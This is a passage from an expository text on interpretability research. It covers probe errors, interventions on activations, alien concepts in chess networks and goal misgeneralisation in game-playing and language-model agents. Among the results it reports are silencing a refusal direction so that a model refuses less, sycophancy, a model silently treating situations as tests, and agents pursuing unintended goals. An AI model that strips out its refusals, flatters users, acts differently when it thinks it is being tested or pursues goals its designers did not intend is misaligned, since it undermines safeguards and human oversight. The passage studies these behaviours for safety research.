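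### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

The distinction that Theodoridis and colleagues draw between perceptual and cognitive failures of driving models depends on this comparison. For the main comparison, they trained probes on the last token's activations after the final layer, where only one linear step remains before the model's answer. These are results for one model, InternVL3.5, with the object five metres away:

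| Question | Model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 53.0% | 63.0% |
| How many pedestrians are ahead? | 75.8% | 84.6% |

The model's failure on the blinker question is clearly cognitive, because the model does no better than guessing while the probe is almost perfect. Its failure on walking direction looks perceptual, since the probe does badly too.

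Theodoridis and colleagues compared overall accuracies, not results on individual images. This makes little difference for the blinker, because the model is wrong half the time and the probe almost never is, so the probe must be right on almost all the images the model gets wrong. For counting pedestrians, though, the share of images where the probe is right and the model wrong could be anywhere from 8.8% to 24.2%, so the model's errors could be mostly cognitive or mostly perceptual.

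Even a clear cognitive failure may have a mundane cause. The researchers found that tokens with nearly the same meaning, such as "two" and "tw", can split the probability of the right answer, so a wrong answer ranks first. A small classifier that used a few such tokens closed most of the gap between model and probe in some cases but did not help in others.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, compared individual cases. In each prompt, they paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens and asked which action went with one of the nouns. On the questions a model got wrong, a linear probe identified the correct action 29% of the time for the median model and 65% for the best. Guessing among the eight actions would be correct 12.5% of the time.

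They then tested whether the correct reading could change the answer. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they shifted the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's reading, without using the correct answer. On a version of the task with six pairs, this raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 32% to 75%. It corrected 67% of the model's errors, while a random shift of the same size corrected 8%. In this case the model failed to use our concept even though its activations carried the right answer in a form that could affect the output, so these errors are not evidence of a different concept.

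### Changing the board in OthelloGPT

Intervening can also confirm a revised concept. For OthelloGPT, relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours" made them readable by a linear probe. Nanda and colleagues then intervened on the directions the probe had found to test whether the network's predicted moves depend on them.

They took 1,000 unfinished games and chose one square to change in each. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at several layers:

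z′ = z + αv

Here v is the direction and α scales it. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction instead. The list of past moves stayed the same, so only the activations represented the altered board.

Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If a disc on D5 now belongs to the player about to move, any move that was legal only because it trapped that disc becomes illegal, and the player can now trap opposing discs between D5 and a newly placed disc. If the altered board had N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

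| Change | Errors per game, no intervention | Errors per game, after adding the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These figures are error counts, not percentages. After a flip, the network made about one error in every ten games, measured against the edited board, which never occurred in the game. The earlier method, which adjusted the activations step by step using a nonlinear probe, did about equally well on flips (0.12) and worse on erasures (0.11).

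The published comparison does not include a random direction of the same size. This omission is less serious here than it would usually be, because a random direction is very unlikely to produce the exact set of legal moves for one particular altered board.

The result also favours ownership over colour. Adding the "mine" direction makes a disc black on Black's turns and white on White's, which would not happen if the network relied on a fixed direction for colour. Even late in the game, when the network may have a shortcut for finding legal moves, the intervention reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per game, so the network still uses its representation of the board.

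### Detecting, steering and silencing

A researcher can use a probe's direction in three ways. Detecting means measuring how far the activations lie along the direction. Steering means adding the direction to the activations, as in OthelloGPT, to test whether a push along it is enough to produce a behaviour. Silencing means removing the activations' existing component along the direction, with the same subtraction used before clustering the probe's errors. If the behaviour changes, it depended on that component.

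A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. In 2026, experiments on several families of language models looked at refusal and at sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They used two kinds of direction, one from a mean-difference probe and one from logistic regression. In the cases below, both detected the behaviour well and steered it, but silencing gave mixed results:

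| Behaviour | Silencing the mean-difference direction | Silencing the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama 3 | Worked | Worked |
| Refusal, Gemma 2 | Refusals rose by 3 points | Worked |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3 | Worked | No effect |

A confounder probably explains the odd result for Gemma. If the requests a model refuses tend to be more formal, the difference between the averages is partly a direction for formality. Removing that direction may mostly remove formality and leave the cause of the refusals in place. When the experimenter first removed the largest source of variation within each class, removing the new direction reduced refusals by 17 points.

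Steering can also fail. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 2 model questions about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But adding the mean-difference direction for "invented" made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

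A second direction, built from the model's output weights, detected invented things about equally well but was almost at right angles to the first. Activations with thousands of dimensions can contain many such directions, and a high AUROC does not show which of them, if any, the model uses.

In the same model, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. The researchers built that direction from the output weights for the two competing first tokens, so adding it raises the score of one token relative to the other almost by definition.

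A silencing test needs its own controls. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can restore what an earlier one has lost. As a control, it removed a random direction on the same 50 questions. This changed the wording of 42 answers but not the behaviour, so the control was strong enough to affect the model's output. McNemar's exact test counts only the questions on which the behaviour changed. If nine change, all in the same way, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%.

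### What a failed intervention shows

If silencing a direction has no effect, the obvious conclusion is that the model does not use it. But the model may also store the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* gives a minimal example in which a network writes a yes/no value y into two activations:

h = (y, y)

If two activations each encode y, a probe that reads only the first fails when the researcher sets that activation to zero, but a new probe can still read y from the second. The network's behaviour does not change if it reads y from the second activation. The researcher would then conclude that the network ignores y, although it depends on y completely.

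The remedy is to train a new probe after the removal. In the small networks that *Refit the Probe* studied, the new probe nearly always did as well as the original, so removing one direction deleted almost no information. *Refit the Probe* then removed directions one at a time, training a new probe after each, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. Two of the tasks were to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s and to combine a series of reorderings. On these, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 3.9% for the same number of random directions.

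The tenth combination included one convincing negative result. In one trained network, 23 removals lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task. It therefore did not need a linearly readable version of the answer at that layer, though it could have kept a nonlinear one.

Lovering and Pavlick's networks also failed a silencing test. After they removed one direction for layout, their layout probe was close to chance, but the class predictions still distinguished layouts far better than chance. Those predictions came from a linear classifier applied to the same altered activations, so information about layout must have survived. Removing more directions damaged the other properties as well. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that requires interventions to be both complete and selective, and this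 one was only one at a time.

An intervention sometimes fails because the researcher made it in the wrong place. Ravulapalli and colleagues checked for this by pushing the activations towards the correct answer instead of the probe's reading. This fixed 94% of Pythia-1.4B's errors but only 18% of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's, so even a perfect probe could not have corrected most of DeepSeek-Coder's errors at the layer they chose. Nanda and colleagues also had to intervene at several layers of OthelloGPT, perhaps because later layers still used information from earlier ones or undid the change.

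A successful intervention can also mislead, because a large enough push may change the output through a route the model does not normally use. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping pushes small, comparing them with pushes of the same size in random directions, and checking that unrelated answers stay the same.

### When the model can be said to use a different concept

The most informative intervention is one for which the human concept and the revised concept predict different outputs. Suppose the revised concept is "looks like a dog, with snow counting as evidence against". The researcher trains a probe for snow and removes everything the probe can read from the activations for a photograph of a husky in snow. If the revised concept is right, the model should now output "dog", but after the same removal it should still output "not dog" for a wolf in snow. Adding the snow direction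 to the activations for a photograph of a dog on a sofa should make "dog" less likely.

How much a researcher can conclude depends on both tests. The table assumes that the probe's errors have persisted after retraining and recurred in new data.

| Errors, case by case | Intervention | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model and probe share far more errors than chance predicts | Output changes as the revised concept predicts | The model holds and uses a different concept |
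| Same | No effect, but a new probe still reads the revised concept | Undecided, because the information may be stored in several places |
| Same | No effect, and no probe reads the revised concept any more | The model probably does not use it at that layer |
| Model is right where the probe is wrong | Changing what the probe reads has no effect | The mismatch, if real, does not affect this behaviour |
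| Model is wrong where the probe is right | Pushing towards the probe's reading corrects the answer | The model holds our concept but does not act on it |

Only the top row justifies the full claim. Shared errors without an intervention could come from hard inputs, and a successful intervention without shared errors could work through a route that the model rarely uses.

The work on OthelloGPT comes close to meeting this standard. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc in the network's representation of the board, and its moves then fitted the altered board. If the network had relied on another copy of the original board, its moves would have continued to fit the original. This tests much the same thing as removing all information about ownership to see whether the network can manage without it, which they did not do.

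## When no human concept fits the errors

Sometimes a probe's errors keep a pattern whatever the researcher tries. The same slice of errors recurs in new data, a retrained probe makes the same mistakes, and every revision of the concept leaves a new pattern of errors. The model may then be using an alien concept, which no short combination of human concepts describes well, but residuals alone cannot establish this.

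### What residuals leave open

If the probe correctly reads the model's own yes/no concept, the model's value is the opposite of the label wherever the probe makes an error and the same as the label everywhere else. The researcher then knows which test inputs the model's concept applies to. Freiesleben distinguishes defining a concept by listing the things it applies to from defining it by the properties those things must have. Residuals give only part of the list, and many different properties could produce it. For example, "snow counts against a dog", "a blurred outline counts against a dog" and some property that nobody has a word for could all produce the same errors on the test inputs but would give different answers for a dog in fog.

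A linear probe also discards most of what the network computes. Any change in the activations that is orthogonal to the probe's weights w leaves the residual unchanged.

Looking for a second direction in the same layer helps less than one might expect. An ordinary least-squares probe chooses its weights so that, on the training data,

Σᵢ rᵢ zᵢ = 0

This means the residuals are uncorrelated with every activation, and so with every linear direction. For other linear probes, this is only roughly true. If the errors still have a pattern, that pattern must depend nonlinearly on the activations, come from information at another layer or token, or come from the labels. We can't train a probe for the unknown concept either. Freiesleben points out that methods that learn a concept from labelled examples cannot find a non-human one, because nobody can supply the examples.

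### Does a fall in probe accuracy reveal an alien concept?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, from October 2025, argues that a chess network moves away from human concepts in its deeper layers. The network is an 18-layer transformer that chooses moves without search. It plays standard chess at grandmaster level but is closer to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start of each game so that memorised openings are useless.

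The researchers probed for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, where pawns protect a knight deep in enemy territory. The standard positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of puzzles sorted by theme. For Chess960, strong players labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives each probe's accuracy, averaged over the six concepts:

| Probe | Standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on both | Chess960 only |
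|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse vector | 82.1% | 73.9% | 82.8% | 72.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 65.3% |
| Small neural network, all tokens | 62.5% | 55.1% | 64.1% | 59.5% |

Accuracy fell for every concept and every probe when the test positions came from Chess960. The paper describes the drop as 10–20%, but in percentage points it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 and averages 7.6. The paper concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not grasp the abstract concepts.

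Some of the drop may come from the probes. When the training data included both kinds of position, the sparse vector's average did not fall, even though some test positions were from Chess960. Separate scores for those positions would show whether retraining fixed the problem. Probes trained only on Chess960 had low accuracy, but they had very few examples to learn from. The network also plays Chess960 badly, so its activations may contain less information about strategy there.

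The sparse vector was right 80–85% of the time for well-defined concepts at layers 2 to 5, but accuracies at layer 15 were typically 50–65%. The paper concludes from this drop that deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

However, the sparse vector and logistic regression both use the activations at the token for the move the network had chosen. In an early layer, these activations probably still mostly encode the move itself. One of the six concepts is the advance of the a-, b- or c-pawn, which a probe could often detect from the move alone. A classifier given only the move would provide a baseline for these scores. If it reached 80%, the scores would no longer suggest that the early layers are especially human. The study also reports no results for random labels or an untrained network.

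The low accuracy in late layers is ambiguous too. AlphaZero's piece counts also become harder to read at later layers, and that isn't a good reason to think it counts pieces in an alien way. If a different concept had replaced the human one, the late-layer probes should make systematic errors on a describable, or at least recurring, set of positions. The paper gives only accuracies, so it does not show whether they do.

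*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of sparse vector on Strategic Test Suite concepts in AlphaZero itself and found no such fall near the output. The vectors satisfied 92% of the test comparisons at the end of the network's main trunk and 90% in the part that chooses moves. The study used activations for the whole board, which could explain much of the difference. Evidently, a network can play strongly without losing these concepts in its late layers.

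### Concept frustration

Relationships among known concepts can also suggest that another concept is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who believe the Earth is flat and describe every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other, so the two distances are negatively correlated. But someone who goes underground gets closer to both, because distances are shorter on a smaller sphere. These people have no concept of depth, so they cannot make sense of how the two distances behave.

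For two known concepts, 1 and 2, and a candidate for the missing one, j, frustration means that

sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ · S₂ⱼ)

Here Z₁₂ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are their similarities to the candidate. In the example, all three are negative, so the left side is negative and the right side is positive. This is mathematically possible. For example, the hours a person spends on work, sleep and leisure can all be negatively correlated with one another.

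To test for frustration, Parisini and colleagues train three models on the same activations. A concept bottleneck model supplies a direction for each known concept, a sparse autoencoder supplies candidate directions, and a small neural network learns to predict the final answer directly. They use this last network to measure how similar two directions, q and d, are:

similarity ∝ average of p(1 − p) (g · q)(g · d)

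The network gives the answer a probability p, and g measures how the answer's score would change with each activation. Two directions count as similar if moving along either changes the answer in the same way, and inputs where the network is unsure count most. The frustration score for a pair of known concepts is the largest |S₁ⱼ · S₂ⱼ| among the candidates that satisfy the definition, or zero if none do.

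In 50 simulations of each geometry, the score was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005). Ordinary cosine similarity did not separate the two (p = 0.12). The researchers then generated 600 datasets in which they controlled how the hidden concepts related to the known ones. Frustration raised the score and made the bottleneck model less accurate.

They also derived the best accuracy that known concepts allow in this synthetic setting. If K is the variance of the task's underlying score that the known concepts can predict, and U is the variance they cannot, then

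best accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √(K / U)

This gives 75% when K and U are equal, and 67% when U is three times K. Frustration can lower K because the hidden concept partly cancels the effect of the known concepts.

One weakness of the score is that it would be zero if the small network were linear. In that case g would be the same for every input, so every similarity would be exactly 1 or −1, and the two sides of the definition would always have the same sign. In the 600 synthetic datasets, the ideal predictor has a linear boundary, and its g always points in the same direction. A perfectly trained network would therefore show no frustration, whatever was missing. The differences that Parisini and colleagues measured must come from how their trained networks departed from that ideal, and it is unclear how reliably this would happen elsewhere.

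They also ran two tests on real data, in which they left out a concept they already knew about:

| Task | Known concepts | Concept left out |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting sarcastic headlines | Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | Strength of sentiment |
| Telling gulls from terns | White upperparts, gull-like shape | Solid wing pattern |

In both tasks, the score fell when the researchers added the missing concept, but the result is only narrowly significant (p = 0.049), and the calculation treats ten cross-validation folds as independent although their training data overlap. The researchers had chosen these concepts because they formed a frustrated triple, so nobody has yet used a high score to discover a concept that wasn't already listed. A high score also wouldn't show that the missing concept is alien, since "solid wing pattern" is an ordinary description. Nor does a low score rule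 out a missing concept, because one that is unrelated to the known concepts causes no frustration.

### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts directly. They took positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rejected, and found a sparse vector v such that

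v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it increased or preserved something, v may be a direction for that something.

This produced many vectors, most of them useless. To filter them, the researchers tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions exemplifying the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a remaining vector only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions from human games could, which removed 27.1% of those left.

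The comparison with human games also provided some general evidence of novelty. Across 17,184 positions from each source, AlphaZero's layer 19 activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for its own games and 7,857 for human games. But both figures describe AlphaZero's activations rather than human knowledge, so a direction that human games rarely activate may represent a concept people lack, or a familiar concept in a kind of position people avoid.

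Four of the world's best players then tried to learn the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and calculations, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages represent 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 after. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gain, but the later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do. A control group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped rule out these explanations. The researchers did use such a control when teaching networks, which learned more from positions chosen for the concept than from random ones.

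The concepts also look less strange when compared with familiar chess ideas. One is strongly linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Another is linked to active rooks and, negatively, to king safety. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats a concept as relevant. For example, it gives less weight to material and will push pawns in front of its own king. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* calls these concepts alien but learnable. If "more space, even if the king is less safe" captures most of one, that concept is a short combination of human concepts and not alien in the stricter sense.

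### Describing what is left over

A more general approach is to remove what the human concepts explain and look for features in the remainder. Suppose the researcher has probes for dog, snow, grass and a hundred other things. With their weights as the columns of a matrix W, the part of the activations that none of them reads is

z′ = z − W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on z′ and check which of its features predict the dog probe's residuals on new inputs. These features are nonlinear functions of the activations, so they can predict residuals that another linear direction cannot. The researcher should also run the same autoencoder on the original z, because the leftover pattern may depend on a combination of dog and snow that the subtraction removed.

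Autoencoders also fail to capture part of a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations with the best reconstructions then available made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A concept with no human equivalent could easily have been in the part those reconstructions missed.

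If a feature predicts the residuals, it needs a name, and *We Can't Understand AI* proposes inventing one. Its technique adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. One such word stands for what the model itself treats as a good answer. People can use the word in ordinary prompts and study the answers to work out what it means.

The paper acknowledges that a word can refer to a concept without explaining it. It also accepts that any concept may be describable at length in existing words, but argues that such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. "House" is useful partly because it can form "houseboat", which would be hard to do with a paragraph-long definition. So the case for new words does not require that some concepts be impossible for people to express.

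Other tools translate activations into existing words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. In Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it, and other methods supported these findings.

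For an error slice that no human concept fits, the quality of the reconstruction is as interesting as the text. If descriptions of dogs in snow rebuild the activations much less accurately than other descriptions do, they may be leaving out some of the information in the activations. Good reconstruction is harder to interpret, because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The two copies of the model could come to rely on word choices that carry information only for them. To check for this, someone could paraphrase each description and test whether the reconstruction is still good.

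*Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes the J++ lens as an early result. The lens applies a linear map to a layer's activations, reads off words, and filters out those that seem spurious. This makes the output cleaner, but a concept with no matching word might appear as an odd list of words that the filter removes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect activations directly as increasingly urgent, because more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

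### Alien concept, familiar mixture or noise?

The case for alien concepts starts from behaviour that people find hard to explain. Adding noise too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who concluded that classifiers respond to patterns that people do not use but that reliably predict the right answer in natural photographs. *We Can't Understand AI* predicts that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as systems surpass people, because we can't yet describe how to do tasks that are beyond our own abilities.

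Errors that no human concept fits may simply reflect familiar features in unfamiliar proportions, plus noise. AlphaZero's links to space and king safety fit this explanation well, and many of the classifiers' unfamiliar patterns may be textures. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises recent work on language models by the company Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, and that most of the neurons had a single role that people could name. However, these results are averages over typical text, and an alien concept that matters on one input in a thousand would barely affect them.

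Three tests would help to separate the explanations:

| Test on new inputs | Noise | Familiar mixture | Alien concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the residuals from the activations with a nonlinear model | Fails | Works | Works |
| Predict them from a few named concepts | Fails | Works nearly as well | Works much less well |
| Give people a written description and ask them to predict the errors | Fails | Works | Fails |

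Suppose a nonlinear model predicts 40% of the variance in the residuals on new inputs. If five named concepts and their combinations predict 36%, they account for most of the predictable error. If they predict only 4%, most of it depends on something else. The number of concepts has to be small and fixed in advance, because 1,024 independent directions can reproduce any point in a layer with 1,024 activations, whatever the directions are called. Comparing the named concepts with the same number of random directions would show how much of the prediction comes just from having that many directions to fit.

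If none of the concepts tried fits the errors, whether there were five or fifty, the right human concept may just not have been on the list. To look for it, the researcher can show one group of people examples from the slice, as Schut and colleagues did with chess puzzles, and show a second group random examples. If the first group learns to predict the model's errors, they can write down what they think they have learned, and newcomers can try to predict the errors from that description. Freiesleben counts a concept as human once at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so if the newcomers succeed, the concept is no longer alien. If the newcomers fail but the first group can still predict the errors, the first group has learned to recognise something they can't yet put into words.

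## Using probe errors to look for goal misgeneralisation

An agent can share all our concepts and still pursue something its designers did not want. The coin-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues trained may be an example, because it ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. Errors from a coin probe could not have revealed this before someone moved the coin, and even afterwards they could reveal only a fault in the agent's concept of the coin.

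### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour towards whatever earns reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

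When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still collected it fairly often, because a run to the end of the level can hit the coin by accident. They therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023) shows why this baseline is needed. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, but the difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Telling those two rates apart reliably would take about 2,900 levels per agent. Far fewer would be needed if the coin were on a side path that a run to the end never crosses.

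Slightly varying the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues got much better results even when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere.

### Why ordinary levels cannot separate two goals

Let c(x) be 1 if the coin is close to the agent and 0 otherwise, and let e(x) be 1 if the end of the level is close. In every training level c(x) = e(x), so for any probe g

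c(x) − g(z(x)) = e(x) − g(z(x))

The residuals are identical for both concepts, whatever the layer, probe type or grouping of errors. Truth and the expected answer coincided in the same way in Jayabahu's secret-bit game. The agent's rewards are ambiguous too, since "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same points. Langosco and colleagues compare this to inferring someone's goals from their behaviour, where several goals can fit everything observed.

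The two labels differ on a level with the coin in the middle, which we call a separating level. Near that coin, c is 1 and e is 0, so the residuals are 1 − g and −g. Their sizes add up to 1, which means that a probe close to one label must be far from the other.

Training a probe on ordinary levels and testing it on separating ones shows which feature the probe learned, but the agent may use a different feature. To study the agent's concept of a coin, a researcher should train a new probe on some separating levels and compute its residuals on others.

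### A malformed concept or a different aim

Suppose the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level. It may have learned a malformed concept, such as "coin against a wall", so that its activations barely respond to a coin anywhere else. The new probe would then keep missing coins in the middle, and the fault would show up in its residuals. Or the agent may represent the coin well and head for the end anyway, in which case the probe would find the coin every time and its residuals would give no sign of the misgeneralisation.

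A related agent seems closer to the second case. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

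A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that track the cheese. They replaced the activations of those 11 channels with ones from another maze. This changed the most likely move at a fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze.

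The network therefore represents the cheese's location and uses it, but the mouse sometimes goes to the corner regardless. A probe for the cheese's location would probably do well even in mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". This suggests that the mouse has more than one goal and that the maze's layout affects which one it pursues.

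Langosco and colleagues also examined their CoinRun agent's critic, which is closer to a probe for the goal itself. The agent's actor chooses moves, and its critic predicts future reward. The critic's prediction error is a residual, though its label is reward instead of a human concept. On 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. One might conclude from its errors that the agent's goal is to reach the wall at the end of the level.

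To test this, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right. We can therefore read accurately what one part of an agent values and still mispredict what the agent does.

### Decoding a language model's map

Probe errors might also help to explain an agent's mistakes. An agent that takes a wrong turn may have the intended goal but misjudge where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model. The model had to reach a goal square on a text grid, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes.

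They trained probes on activations from just before the model began to reason about its move. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Repeating this for every square gives a decoded map. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time. Its highest accuracy was 75.7%, on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%.

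Arghal and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. However, the linear probe could not have drawn a proper map even if the model stored the goal's coordinates linearly. Its score for each type of square is

score = w · z + a · (row) + b · (column) + d

The activations z are the same for every square of a grid, so they raise or lower every square's score equally. They cannot make "goal" more likely in one corner and less likely in another, because the probe would have to multiply activations by coordinates to do that. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each square, as Nanda and colleagues did for the Othello board, or predict the goal's row and column directly.

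The 75.7% should also be compared with a baseline that ignores the activations. In an 11 × 11 grid with no inner walls, labelling the border "wall" and everything else "open" would get 119 of 121 squares right. The probe's estimates of the agent and goal positions are more convincing. Even on 15 × 15 grids, they were on average less than two steps from the true squares, while two random inner squares are on average more than eight steps apart.

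### Do the decoded maps explain the mistakes?

Arghal and colleagues next worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, account for a substantial share of the failures.

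Some mistakes would look optimal on the probe's map even if the map's errors were only noise. Suppose the goal is straight above the agent in an open room and the agent moves right. If the probe places the goal one column too far to the right, the move counts as optimal, regardless of where the model represented the goal. A goal placed at random would make a move to the right look optimal roughly half the time. In a maze with a single route, fewer moves can be optimal, so fewer mistakes should look optimal by chance. The results follow this pattern, with 88.4% of mistakes looking optimal on the probe's map at the lowest wall density that produced any mistakes and 37.4% in the densest mazes.

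The study reports no baseline for this. A researcher could estimate one by shuffling the probe's errors between grids of the same size and density. If the probe placed the goal two columns too far left on one grid, the researcher would move the true goal two columns left on another and count how many of the agent's mistakes there would be correct on the altered map. If shuffled errors accounted for 50% of the mistakes, the decoded maps would explain only about 8 percentage points more than noise, whereas a figure of 20% would make Arghal and colleagues' interpretation much stronger.

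The published averages allow a rougher test. When a move is optimal on only one of the two grids, we can see which grid it fits. On 15 × 15 grids, 21.3% of moves were suboptimal on the true grid and the decoded map excused 60.1% of those, so about 12.8% of all moves were optimal only on the decoded map. The same arithmetic gives the other figures:

| Grid size | Optimal only on the true grid | Optimal only on the decoded map |
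|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| 11 × 11 | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| 13 × 13 | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| 15 × 15 | 13.0% | 12.8% |

If the model acted on the decoded map, the right-hand column should be larger, but the true grid does at least as well at every size, so the decoded map must contain many errors that the model does not act on. Arghal and colleagues also noticed that the moves fit the true grid better, and suggested that choosing a single square for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the true grid did. But extra candidates give a move more chances to count as optimal, so this comparison needs a shuffled baseline too.

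They also replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal had moved. Doing this at one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Doing it at all layers at once did change the move, when the replaced activations were at the grid tokens or at the last token before the answer. The grid stays in the prompt, so the model can attend to it while reasoning and may not need the map that the probe decodes. This fits the better match with the true grid.

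### A key that opens nothing

The same study found behaviour that looks more like a misplaced goal. Some grids had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Some of those moves would have gone in that direction anyway, so the 75% needs a comparison with the same grids without a key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, the model took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs and in 75.5% of matched runs without a key. With about 100 runs of each, that difference could easily be chance.

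Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had found something similar in an agent that earned rewards only for opening chests. They trained it where keys were scarce and tested it where keys were plentiful, and it went out of its way to collect keys that it couldn't use. A probe might locate the useless keys correctly in both cases, and its residuals would then not help explain why the agents went for them. The chest agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. A probe might help explain this mistake, since the agent may have confused the displayed keys with keys in the maze.

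### Monitors for the next action

It would be useful for AI safety to detect from a model's activations that it is about to do something harmful. Three negative results presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 suggest that this is harder than high probe scores imply. Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods on three model families in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*.

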